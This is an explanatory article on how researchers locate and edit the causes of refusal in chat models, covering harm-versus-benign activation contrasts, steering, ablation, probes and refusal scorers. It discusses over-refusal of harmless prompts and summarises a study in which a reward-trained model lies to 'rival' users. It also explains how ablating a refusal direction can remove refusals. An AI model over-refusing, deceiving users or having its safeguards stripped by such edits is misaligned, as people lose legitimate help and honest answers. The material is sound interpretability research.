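# Harmful-versus-benign activation contrasts and the causes of refusal in language models

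## Refusal, activations and the parts of a model that can be edited

Refusal is a response in which a language model declines a request. Developers train chat models to refuse requests that could lead to serious harm and to answer everything else, but the models still answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones (over-refusal). Declining a request for lack of knowledge is a separate behaviour called knowledge abstention. Researchers want to know which internal parts of a model produce a refusal, both to explain the behaviour and to correct it.

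Researchers often look for the parts of a model that cause refusal by running harmful and benign prompts through it and finding which internal activations differ most between the two sets. Suppose this turns up a neuron that fires strongly on prompts about explosives. The neuron may help the model refuse, or it may only respond to the topic. If it only responds to the topic, it would fire just as strongly on a question about quarry blasting, and the refusal would be computed elsewhere in the model. The recorded difference between the two sets would look the same in either case.

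*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* describes an experiment on Gemma-2-2b-it, a small chat model from Google. The researchers wrote three prompts near the border between refusal and compliance, and the model answered all three. One prompt concerned a wet-lab experiment, and the researchers found a feature for infectious disease inside the model that was relevant to it. When they artificially strengthened this feature, the model refused, and its refusal fitted the topic. This shows that a topic feature can push a model into refusing, but not whether the model relies on that feature when it refuses without intervention.

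### How a prompt becomes a reply

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how the vector at each token position passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it twice. The attention block adds information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block, usually abbreviated MLP, adds the result of processing each position separately. The running total is called the residual stream.

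After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. It uses those scores to choose the next token, then repeats the whole procedure until the reply is complete. Every number computed along the way is an activation and changes with the prompt. The weights were set during training and are the same for all prompts.

A refusal therefore begins as a set of token scores at the end of the prompt. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) reduce these scores to a single number, the refusal margin, which is the model's score for tokens that begin a refusal ("Unfortunately") minus its score for tokens that begin an answer ("Sure"). The margin is convenient because it is available before the model writes anything, but it covers only the opening of the reply.

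### Neurons, weight rows, directions and features

Researchers have used four main kinds of intervention coordinate, meaning the part of the model that the experimenter changes.

The first is the neuron. Each MLP block holds thousands of them. A neuron compares the incoming vector with a pattern stored in its input weights, passes the result through a simple non-linear function, and so arrives at one number, its activation. That number then scales a fixed output vector. Ferrando and colleagues write the output of the block as a sum over its neurons:

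MLP output = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …

Here n₁ is the activation of the first neuron and w₁ is its output vector, which it adds to the residual stream. A neuron's effect on the reply depends on both, and on how later layers process the addition. A neuron with a large activation can have very little influence over refusal if its output vector points in an irrelevant direction.

A weight row is part of the model's fixed weights. Many steps in a model have the form y = Wx + b, where x is the input vector, W a matrix of weights and b a vector of constants. Row i of W produces the i-th number in the output. Eswar and colleagues edit a model by setting one row, and the matching entry of b, to zero. The effect depends on which matrix contains the row. Zeroing a row in one of the matrices that feed the neurons of a modern MLP block sets one neuron's activation to zero on every prompt. If the row is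 in the matrix that carries the block's output back to the residual stream, the edit zeroes one coordinate of that output without turning off any of the block's neurons. Attention blocks also have weight rows. Eswar and colleagues call such a row a "neuron" too, although it is a set of weights and has no activation in the sense above.

Neurons are hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Ferrando and colleagues give two likely reasons. A concept may lie along a mixture of many neurons, and a model may represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some concepts must share dimensions. Researchers therefore also work with directions, which can combine every coordinate of the residual stream. A direction is a vector r of length 1 in the space of activations, and the product x·r measures how far an activation x extends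 along it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes neurons and attention heads, which are part of the architecture, from features, which are hypotheses about the variables a model uses. Calling a direction "the harm direction" is one such hypothesis.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find a whole dictionary of such directions automatically. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that a researcher trains on a model's activations. It has two halves:

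- The encoder takes an activation x and produces a much longer list of feature activations, h = ReLU((x − b)W_enc + c). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training penalises features for being active, so for any one token nearly all the entries are zero.
- The decoder rebuilds the activation from the few features that remain, x̂ = hW_dec + b. Each feature has its own row in W_dec, and that row is a direction in the model's activation space.

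Training sets the constants b and c and the two matrices. An autoencoder can have far more features than the residual stream has dimensions. The GPT-2 autoencoders in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) have about 32,000 features for a residual stream of 768 dimensions, or about 43 times as many.

The reconstructed activation never exactly matches the original. Ferrando and colleagues cite one measurement in which the error accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance, and another in which the errors shifted the model's next-token predictions much more than random noise did. Replacing the original with the reconstruction therefore changes more than the chosen feature.

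### The harm contrast

For a neuron j, the harm contrast is

d_j = (mean activation of j on harmful prompts) − (mean activation of j on benign prompts).

Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, compute this quantity at the last token of each prompt and rank neurons by its absolute size, so a neuron whose activation falls on harmful prompts counts as much as one whose activation rises by the same amount.

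Suppose one harmful prompt in five concerns explosives, and the explosives neuron's activation is 5 on those prompts and 0 on all others. Its mean is then 1 on the harmful list and 0 on the benign list, so d_j = 1. If a fifth of the benign prompts are replaced with questions about quarry blasting, and the neuron responds to them equally, d_j falls to 0 even though the model hasn't changed.

The vector version applies the same subtraction to whole activations:

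r = (mean activation vector on harmful prompts) − (mean activation vector on benign prompts),

with both means taken at the same layer and token position. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, built their case on a vector of this kind in 13 open chat models.

The harm contrast is appealing mostly for practical reasons. It needs only the two lists and forward passes, which are ordinary runs of the model on a prompt. It doesn't need gradients, which would require a backward pass through the network, or auxiliary training, which an SAE would require. Herring and colleagues could run the same procedure on models from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They acknowledge that the method gains simplicity by giving up guarantees of faithfulness, meaning assurance that the chosen neurons account for the behaviour. The formula can't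 provide that assurance because it uses activations and prompt labels but includes neither the neuron's output vector nor the model's reply.

### Steering and ablation

To find out whether a component matters, the experimenter has to change it and watch the output. Two operations do most of the work. Steering adds a multiple of a vector to the activation:

x′ = x + αr.

The magnitude of α sets how far the activation moves, and its sign sets the direction. Every prompt receives the same addition, whatever the activation was before.

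Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along r:

x′ = x − (x·r)r, where r has length 1.

After the edit, x′·r is exactly zero. The amount removed depends on the prompt, since an activation orthogonal to r is unchanged. The two operations therefore test different things, and a component of the model can pass one test and fail the other.

Papers do not all measure strength, α, in the same units, so an α from one paper cannot be compared directly with an α from another. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) first scales r to length 1, so α is a distance in activation space. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) keeps the raw difference between the means, so α = 1 moves the average benign activation to the average harmful one.

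Both operations have simpler counterparts for single components. Multiplying a neuron's activation by zero ablates it, and multiplying by more than one amplifies it. Zeroing a weight row is an ablation that stays in the saved model. SAE features can be ablated in at least two ways, so two papers that report "ablating" a feature may have made different edits. Joad and colleagues set the chosen features to zero, run the decoder, and replace the original activation with the reconstruction, which introduces reconstruction error. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* instead subtracts only the chosen features' decoder contributions from the original activation, which leaves whatever the autoencoder failed to capture unchanged.

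### Deciding what counts as a refusal

All of these experiments report a refusal rate, so they need a way to decide which replies count as refusals. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists three automatic methods. Phrase matching searches the reply for stock wording such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to tell refusals from answers, and it may miss styles of refusal absent from its training data. A model judge is a general-purpose language model that follows written instructions to classify each reply.

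Yang and colleagues tested two methods of detecting refusals against 50 responses they had labelled by hand. Phrase matching caught 36% of the refusals, while a guard model, a classifier built for safety screening, caught 84%. Phrase matching correctly classified all the responses that were not refusals, and the guard model 88% of them. Overall accuracy was 68% for phrase matching and 86% for the guard model. These figures imply that half the responses were refusals, so phrase matching found 9 of 25 and the guard model found 21. The sample is small and comes from one model, which writes out its reasoning before it replies, so the exact figures are not a reliable guide to other models.

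The pattern holds in a broader sample. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) reports a check of a 31-phrase list on 200 responses from 32 models. The list missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined in indirect language, but 93 per cent of the responses it flagged were refusals. Joad and colleagues found a narrower gap on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look similar. Phrase matching agreed with the human consensus on 90.0 per cent of responses, while the classifier WildGuard agreed with it on 96.3 per cent. However, overall agreement makes a phrase list look better at detecting refusals than it is, because it also counts every plain answer that the list correctly leaves unflagged.

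Those XSTest percentages also leave out the 49 responses on which the three human annotators disagreed. Many borderline replies ask for clarification, or say the model can't do something and then help anyway. WildGuard tends to label such replies as refusals. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) uses a model judge with written rules. Under these rules, a reply that only asks for clarification of a vague but benign prompt is ambiguous, and a vague deflection with no content is a refusal. Both conventions are defensible, but they can produce different refusal rates from the same replies.

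In research on mechanisms, an edit may change the scorer's verdict without changing whether the model refuses. If a model refuses 80 of 100 prompts both before and after an edit, but words half of its refusals indirectly afterwards, a phrase list could miss those 40 and show that refusal had halved. This is plausible because Joad and colleagues found that steering along different directions mainly altered how the model refused. Scorers can also count refusals that did not happen. Herring and colleagues saw strong steering reduce some models to degenerate text, which their keyword scorer counted as refusals. Trained classifiers can be misled too. Eswar and colleagues, who select weight rows with the refusal margin and score replies with a single classifier, point out that both respond to refusal-like openings. A model that had learned only to open its replies that way would count as refusing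 on both measures. They regard their results on unfamiliar categories of harm as evidence against this, and say that a judge less tied to set wording would be the definitive check.

### Three claims about one component

With a component, an edit and a scorer in hand, a researcher can make three claims of increasing strength.

*The component tracks harm.* This means that its activation differs between harmful and benign prompts, including prompts not used to choose it. Comparing its activation on fresh harmful and benign prompts is enough to support this claim. Ferrando and colleagues make the same point about probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property off a model's activations. A probe's high accuracy shows that the information is present, but it is no evidence that the model uses that information for its predictions.

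Editing a component counts as changing refusal if steering or ablating it changes the refusal rate, as measured by a scorer that can tell a refusal from a change of wording. The infectious-disease feature meets this standard in at least one case.

*The model uses the component to refuse.* This claim means that the model's behaviour depends on the component at the values it takes without intervention. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, separate this claim from sufficiency, the degree to which editing the component is enough to produce the behaviour, and test both with values recorded on natural inputs. They distrust ordinary steering as evidence of use because it can push a feature far outside its normal range, where a refusal may come about through pathways that the model does not ordinarily use.

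## Why a difference between prompt groups need not be a cause

The harm contrast doesn't measure what the rest of the model does with a component's activation, so components with quite different roles in refusal can have equally large contrasts. All of them are discriminative features, meaning that their activations separate harmful from benign prompts, but distinguishing their roles requires other evidence.

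### What a discriminative feature can be

Some features that distinguish harmful from benign prompts cause refusal only indirectly. Suppose a model first classifies a request as dangerous or safe, then uses that classification to select a response. Changing a component that represents the classification changes whether the model refuses, but only through its effect on later components. This component may still be fully active on a harmful prompt that the model answers.

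Other components are part of the refusal decision. They are active when the model is about to refuse for any reason, so they should also be active when it wrongly refuses a harmless question. Their activity differs between harmful and benign prompts only because the model refuses most harmful prompts and few benign ones.

A component can also be an unread correlate, which differs between the two groups but has no influence on refusal. The explosives neuron may be one. Topic is the obvious source of such differences, but phrasing, prompt length and the dataset that supplied the prompts can also produce them. "Unread" applies only to refusal, and the model may well need the explosives neuron to write a sensible answer about quarrying.

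Lastly, a component may be a marker of benign content, such as a neuron that responds to recipes. Its harm contrast is negative, but a ranking by absolute size puts it next to neurons that respond to harm. It may push the model towards answering, or it may have no effect on whether the model answers. In both cases it barely activates on harmful prompts, so switching it off on those prompts won't change much.

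### AdvBench against Alpaca

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, computed a refusal direction from 450 prompts in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and 450 in Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset. The direction is the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the last token. Both groups had the same system prompt and chat format, so formatting can't explain this difference, but anything else that distinguishes the datasets could.

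Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, measured how well a direction from these two sources separates harmful from harmless prompts that share a topic. For each of five models, the direction was again a difference of means, computed from 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts. Schwarz scored new prompts by how far their activations extended along it and reported AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). AUROC was between 0.996 and 0.999 on 320 further AdvBench prompts and the 250 harmless prompts of XSTest. It fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on 70 pairs that each matched a harmful request with legitimate work on the same topic.

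Two classifiers that used only short sequences of words or characters from the text did almost as well on the first test, scoring 0.976 and 0.987. On the matched pairs they were close to guessing, scoring 0.535 and 0.567. The activations therefore contained information about harm that the text classifiers had not learned, but a classifier needed very little of that information to score almost perfectly on the first test.

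The activations also contained information that the AdvBench–Alpaca direction missed. In the three models where Schwarz trained classifiers directly on matched pairs, they scored 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs. A word-based classifier trained the same way scored 0.955, so even these carefully reviewed pairs contain verbal clues to which prompt is harmful. Two of the five models were community versions with altered refusal behaviour, and Schwarz took the maximum over token positions, whereas Zhong and Li used the last token. Schwarz's figures are therefore a reason for caution about Zhong and Li's direction, but they do not measure that direction itself.

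Phrasing is another confound. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on AdvBench and Alpaca, then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the AdvBench prompts while keeping their sentence structure. Instructions for making a bomb, for example, became instructions for making bread. The probes were at least 99% accurate on the original data but only 21 to 26% accurate on the harmless rewrites, labelling about three in four of them harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content, accuracy rose to between 83% and almost 100%. Alpaca is largely machine-written, so the rephrasing may have worked partly by making the prompts look more like the benign set, which would also be a confound.

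Changing the harmful dataset can produce the opposite error. Probes that Wang and colleagues trained on ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca classified at most 15.2% of AdvBench prompts as harmful, and only 0.4% in one model. A plausible reason is that the probes had learned to tell questions from instructions, since ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, whereas AdvBench and Alpaca consist mostly of instructions.

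It is harder to tell which shortcut a given direction has picked up. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40 to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which use alarming words innocently. Schwarz's directions flagged at most 1.2% of them, even with the threshold set to catch about 95% of harmful prompts. The two studies used different layers, token positions and classifiers, and any of these differences could explain the gap. Topic is also not always the main thing a direction represents. Joad and colleagues rewrote the prompts behind a safety-refusal direction to keep their topic but ask for things the model couldn't do. Steering with the rebuilt direction raised the number of refusals that cited inability from 6 to 26 out of 50, which would be unexpected if the direction had represented only topic.

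The direct remedy is to write benign prompts that closely resemble the harmful ones. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found that in many public safety datasets the words alone are enough to predict the label. They built minimal pairs, in which two examples share every word except those that decide the label. In one pair, a request about printing passable twenty pound notes at home is matched with one about printing stage money. When a word kept appearing only in harmful examples or only in benign ones, they had later pairs use it in the other kind. A contrast over such pairs removes differences in source and most differences in topic and phrasing. It doesn't separate harm from refusal, because a well-trained model will refuse the harmful prompt and answer the benign one.

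### How harm and refusal mix in one direction

A constructed example shows how strongly the two can mix. Suppose an activation vector is

h = Hu + Rv,

where H is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one, and R is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it answers. The vector u is what harmfulness adds to the activation, together with anything else peculiar to the harmful list. The vector v is what refusal adds. Let there be equally many harmful and benign prompts, and let the model refuse 95% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the benign ones.

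Every harmful prompt contains u and no benign prompt does. The refusal part v is present in 95% of harmful prompts and 5% of benign ones, so

harm contrast = u + (0.95 − 0.05)v = u + 0.9v.

The obvious improvement is to sort the prompts by what the model did. Of every 100 refused prompts, 95 are harmful, and of every 100 answered prompts, 5 are. The behaviour contrast is then

behaviour contrast = v + (0.95 − 0.05)u = v + 0.9u.

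Now let u and v be orthogonal, with lengths 3 and 1. The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are orthogonal. The harm contrast's cosine with v is 0.9/√(9 + 0.81) = 0.29, and the behaviour contrast's is 1/√(1 + 7.29) = 0.35. Relabelling hardly helps because the two sets of labels agree on 95% of the prompts, which makes the contrasts nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.998. If the model refused 75% of harmful prompts and 25% of benign ones, the behaviour contrast would be v + 0.5u and its cosine with v would rise to 0.55.

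Comparing refused harmful prompts with answered harmful prompts works much better. H is 1 for all of them, so u cancels and the difference is exactly v. The difference between refused and answered benign prompts is also v.

This comparison is less precise because it depends on the few harmful prompts that the model answers. With 450 harmful prompts and a refusal rate of 95%, the model answers about 22. If the noise is the same for every prompt, the estimate is about 3.3 times as noisy as a contrast between 450 harmful and 450 benign prompts. Real models can answer even fewer. On a separate set of 313 harmful prompts, Zhong and Li's unedited Llama model refused 97.4% and gave real answers to only about 3, because most of its other responses were degenerate text. Their Qwen model refused 69.0%, but most of its other responses were also degenerate, and it answered only about 16. The answered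 prompts may also be milder or vaguer than the refused ones, and the estimate would then include that difference as well as v.

Comparisons within a group have proved useful elsewhere. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) trained a probe to predict from the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning whether its eventual answer would be correct. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, but it might only have recognised hard questions. On a second set of questions, the model's token confidence and simple facts about the question predicted correctness about as well as the probe did. Kirin therefore compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question, which holds difficulty constant, and the probe still scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs. However, steering along directions from such probes did not improve the model's answers.

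A mixed direction can also pass an intervention test. Suppose that only v drives refusal in the constructed example. Adding the harm contrast to a benign activation still adds 0.9v, so the model may well refuse, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the whole direction causes refusal. Ablation is more misleading. A refused harmful prompt has the activation u + v, which lies almost exactly along the harm contrast, so ablating that direction removes 91% of v. A refused benign prompt has the activation v alone, so the same ablation removes only 8% of v. The ablation would appear to precisely remove refusal on harmful prompts while leaving over-refusal almost unchanged.

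### Four neurons and three edits

A second constructed example also specifies how much each component influences the output. Four neurons feed the refusal margin directly. The margin is the sum of their activations, each multiplied by a fixed effect per unit, minus a constant of 5. The model refuses if the margin is above zero.

| Neuron | Harmful mean | Benign mean | Harm contrast | Effect per unit |
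|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| C | 0.5 | 3.5 | −3 | 0.1 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

At these mean activations, the margin is 0.85 for a harmful prompt and −0.35 for a benign one, so the model refuses the first and answers the second. The absolute size of the harm contrast ranks the neurons A, C, B, D. An experimenter can check this ranking with three edits, which change the margin as follows.

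| Neuron | Harmful prompt: replace with benign mean | Harmful prompt: set to zero | Benign prompt: double |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1.5 | −1.8 | +0.3 |
| C | +0.3 | −0.05 | +0.35 |
| D | 0 | −4 | +4 |

Neuron A has the highest contrast ranking, but editing it never changes refusal, because its activation correlates with harmful prompts without affecting the model's output. Neuron C is more active on benign prompts and slightly increases refusal, so restoring its benign value makes the model a little more likely to refuse.

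The other two neurons show why there is no single causal ranking. Replacing values from harmful prompts with values from benign ones ranks B first and gives D no effect. Setting neurons to zero ranks D first, as does doubling them on benign prompts, where even C ranks above B. These results are compatible because the edits measure different effects. B explains why the model treats the two prompts differently. D pushes equally towards refusal on both, so it can't explain the difference, but without it the model would refuse neither. The harm contrast for D is zero however strongly D affects refusal, so a larger sample of prompts would not reveal its effect.

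All the entries come from one rule. Let gⱼ be the gradient of the margin with respect to neuron j, meaning the change in the margin per unit change in its activation, and let δⱼ be the change that the edit makes to that activation. Then

change in margin ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + g₃δ₃ + …

Each neuron's effect is its gradient multiplied by its change. When an edit replaces harmful values with benign ones, neuron j changes by −dⱼ, the negative of the harm contrast, so its effect is −gⱼdⱼ. Ranking neurons by the contrast therefore assumes that all the gradients are equal in size. Zeroing a neuron changes it by minus its activation, which is why D reappears. The rule also applies to directions. Steering by αr changes the margin by about α(g·r), where g is the vector of gradients, so even a long r has no effect if it is orthogonal to g.

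The rule is exact in a linear model, but in a real model the gradient holds only near the activation where it was measured, and large edits can go beyond that range. Suppose two neurons both have activation 1 and a later component adds their sum to the margin, up to a limit of 1. The sum is 2, so the component is at its limit and both gradients are zero. Zeroing either neuron alone changes nothing, as the rule predicts, but zeroing both lowers the margin by 1, although the rule still predicts no change. Because of this kind of backup, a component can matter to refusal even if removing it alone has no effect. Researchers use attribution methods to try to estimate such effects in real models without running every edit.

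### Information that is present but unused

Researchers who study probes made a similar argument years before anyone looked for refusal directions. One objection is that a probe's accuracy may come from the probe itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed training the same probe on a control task with random labels, which it can learn only through its own capacity. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe learns random labels nearly as well as real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence about the model.

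Control tasks also have weaknesses. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe on a control task that gave each distinct word a random part of speech. The probe reached 74.48% accuracy, only 19.80 percentage points below its accuracy on the real task, although the paper's other tests indicated that it was highly selective. This is probably because the model's activations encode which word is present, and the probe needs only that to look up the word's random tag.

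High selectivity also doesn't show that activations encode harm when the harmful prompts come from AdvBench and the benign ones from Alpaca. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, takes high selectivity to indicate that activations encode the target property, but a probe that had learned only to recognise the dataset would also score as highly selective for harm. It would label nearly every prompt correctly, and it would do no better than guessing if each prompt had a random label, because the dataset would no longer predict the label.

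The second objection, which Ferrando and colleagues also raise, is that a model may not use the information a probe finds. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this by removing a property, such as part of speech, from the activations of the language model BERT and measuring how much its word predictions changed. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much removing it changed the predictions. Neuron A is the extreme case because it has the clearest signal of the four but no effect.

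### A truth probe with two possible meanings

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives an example in which two labels coincide completely. The example concerns deception, but the problem has the same form as the mixing of harm and refusal. Jayabahu traces the general objection to Hewitt and Liang and to Belinkov's 2022 survey of probing classifiers.

In the experiment, a model plays a game in which the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change from trial to trial. On ally trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical, so a probe trained only on these trials could be detecting either one, and there is no way to tell which from its training data. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.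 On rival trials the two are opposites, so a score that ranks the trials perfectly by prescribed answer ranks them exactly backwards by the true bit.

Jayabahu used reward training to teach Gemma-2-9B the game, and the resulting model lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the last layer, a truth probe trained on ally trials scored an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the information was still present despite the first probe's low score. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled rival trials, so separating the labels may not account for the whole gain. The prompt also states the bit outright, and the probe may be reading a retained copy of it.

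Ordinary validation does not reveal the problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were trained on ally trials, each with a different prompt wording. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same set of rival trials, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

The causal tests were less conclusive. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, Jayabahu steered along each probe's direction and measured how often the model answered rivals truthfully when the true bit was 1. This rate ranged from 0.161 to 0.929 with steering along the ally-trained probe's direction, but only from 0.365 to 0.524 with the direction from the more accurate truth probe. Neither result shows that the model uses a representation of truth, because steering pushes every trial the same way and a bias towards answering "1" would also raise this rate.

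Ablation was also inconclusive. In the reward-trained model, removing the direction left behaviour unchanged, but a newly trained probe could still recover the bit perfectly from the edited activations, so the edit had not removed the information. Replacing the whole activation at a middle layer with one from an ally trial had a much larger effect, flipping at least 95.5% of answers in Gemma and Qwen models that lied to every rival. Something in that activation must therefore affect the answer, but the replacement changes the user's role, the prescribed answer and the true bit all at once, so it can't show which of them caused the flips.

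A refusal experiment has the same problem if the model refuses every harmful prompt and answers every benign one. The harm contrast and the behaviour contrast are then both u + v, so those prompts cannot separate them. Mismatched cases, such as harmful prompts that the model answers, can separate them, as the rival trials did for truth, but only if there are enough. Jayabahu requires at least 25 examples on the rarer side for a usable split. If a model refuses 95% of harmful prompts, finding 25 that it answers takes about 500 prompts, nearly all of AdvBench's 520.

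## Labelling prompts by harm and by the model's own behaviour

Mismatched cases can also show what an activation represents. The activation for an answered harmful prompt should resemble those for other harmful prompts if it tracks harm, and those for other answered prompts if it tracks refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, ran this test on the chat models Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, and found that the result depended on which token they examined.

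### Harm at one token, refusal at another

A chat model receives the user's instruction inside a template, a fixed set of formatting tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the instruction (the instruction token) with those at the last token of the template, just before the reply (the template token). Both positions can attend to the whole instruction. Earlier work on refusal directions, including work by Arditi and colleagues, had focused on the template token.

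At each layer and position, they averaged the activations of refused harmful prompts to get one centre, μ_RH, and those of answered harmless prompts to get another, μ_AH. They then scored any other activation h by

s(h) = cos(h, μ_RH) − cos(h, μ_AH).

A positive score means that h is closer to the centre of the refused harmful prompts than to the centre of the accepted harmless ones. These centres differ in both harm and refusal, so a positive score on an ordinary harmful prompt could reflect either. The two explanations lead to different predictions only for harmful prompts that the model accepts and harmless prompts that it refuses.

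| Prompt | Score if activations track harm | Score if activations track refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, answered | positive | negative |
| Harmless, refused | negative | positive |

At the instruction token, the average scores matched the harm column in all three models. At the template token, they matched the refusal column. This match began in the early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers of Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also tested the two tokens before the instruction token and every token of the template. When scores were averaged over the middle layers, both mismatched groups matched the harm column only at the instruction token.

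Those are group averages, and individual prompts followed the pattern less consistently. Zhao and colleagues turned the instruction-token score, averaged over layers, into a classifier that labels a prompt harmful if its score is positive. It correctly labelled 100% of the refused harmless prompts for Llama 2, 78.5% for Llama 3 and 91.6% for Qwen2. For answered harmful prompts, the figures were 93.9%, 59.3% and 54.6%. In the two newer models, the classifier therefore works fairly well on refused harmless prompts but only a little better than chance on answered harmful ones. This may be partly due to the threshold, since the researchers say that zero need not be the best choice.

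The harmful prompts are weaker evidence than the harmless ones for another reason. The models refused almost everything in the two main harmful datasets, so Zhao and colleagues collected answered harmful prompts differently for the two positions. For the instruction token, they could use prompts that the models answered only under altered conditions. For the template token, they also needed a third dataset with categories of harm that models answer more often. The reversal between positions therefore comes from comparing partly different prompts as well as different tokens. The refused harmless prompts all came from XSTest, so their reversal is easier to trust.

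Some support comes from changing the model instead of the prompt. After further training made models accept harmful requests, the harm score of those requests at the instruction token hardly changed. This is hard to explain if the score only reflects whether the model is about to refuse.

### Asking the model whether a request could cause harm

Zhao and colleagues next built two steering vectors. The harm direction is the harm contrast at the instruction token, and the refusal direction is the behaviour contrast at the template token. They added each vector to the activations of harmless prompts that the models normally answer.

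Both directions made Llama 3 refuse harmless prompts. The harm direction worked best at layer 9, where the model refused 94% of them, and the refusal direction worked best at layer 11, where it refused 100%. On Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harm direction induced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did, and the researchers suggest that a harm signal may not always be enough to cause a refusal. The two directions were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of about 0.1 on Llama 2. For comparison, the activations of new refused prompts had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those of answered prompts had an average of −0.14.

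A direction that induces refusal may therefore represent either a harm judgment or a refusal decision. The harm direction produced a 94% refusal rate on Llama 3, so a researcher who had found only that direction could easily have mistaken it for the model's refusal mechanism.

Zhao and colleagues designed a task to distinguish vectors that make a request seem more harmful to the model from vectors that only promote refusal. They took a harmless request, appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and instructed the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. An unedited model should reply "No". A vector that makes the request seem more harmful should change the reply to "Certainly", even though the same vector makes the model refuse when given the request alone. A vector that only promotes refusal should leave the reply as "No".

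On Qwen2, steering along the harm direction changed replies to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left them as "No". Results were similar on Llama 3 and with other wordings of the question, although the researchers had to adapt the wording to each model because some models answered the request instead of the question. Directions taken from neighbouring tokens changed fewer replies than the direction taken from the instruction token.

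The result for the harm direction is more convincing, because a change in judged harm explains both the refusals and the "Certainly". A vector that simply made the model more negative could explain only the refusals, and one that made it more agreeable could explain only the "Certainly".

The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. The model should reply "No" if its judgment hasn't changed, but it would also reply "No" if its judgment had changed and the vector had then forced a negative word. Steering the other way on harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", which makes little sense as a judgment that the request had become harmful. It seems more likely that this vector controls whether the reply opens negatively or positively.

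The comparison between the two vectors was also uneven. Zhao and colleagues added the harm direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every input token because it had almost no effect when confined to the request. They compared the directions with each other but not with random vectors of the same length, a control that later proved important. They fairly describe their paper as an existence proof that harm can be separable from refusal in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

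The harm direction also varies with the category of risk. Zhao and colleagues built a separate direction for each of several categories on Qwen2. The harm direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for the other categories. The corresponding figure for refusal directions was 0.89, though Joad and colleagues found refusal directions that do vary by category. Zhao and colleagues also used the question task to test how well different harm directions could reverse the model's judgment of prompts about hate and violence. The direction from the same category succeeded on every prompt, the one from political campaigning on 32%, and the average over all categories on 52%. A harm contrast over a mixed list of prompts is a similar average, so it may represent any one category poorly.

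### What the choice of token selects

Zhao and colleagues built the centres for both the harm and refusal directions mainly from harmful prompts that the models refused and harmless prompts that they answered, so the harm and refusal labels nearly coincide. They separated the two directions by taking activations at different tokens.

In the notation of the earlier constructed example, the contrast at each token position is u + v, where u represents harm and v represents refusal. If u and v are orthogonal and u is three times as long as v at the instruction token, the contrast there has a cosine of 0.32 with v. If v is instead three times as long as u at the template token, the cosine there is 0.95. A researcher can therefore get a mostly-harm or a mostly-refusal vector from the same labelled prompts by choosing the token position. This may be why Arditi and colleagues' contrast worked so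 well as a refusal direction even though they built it from harmful and harmless prompts.

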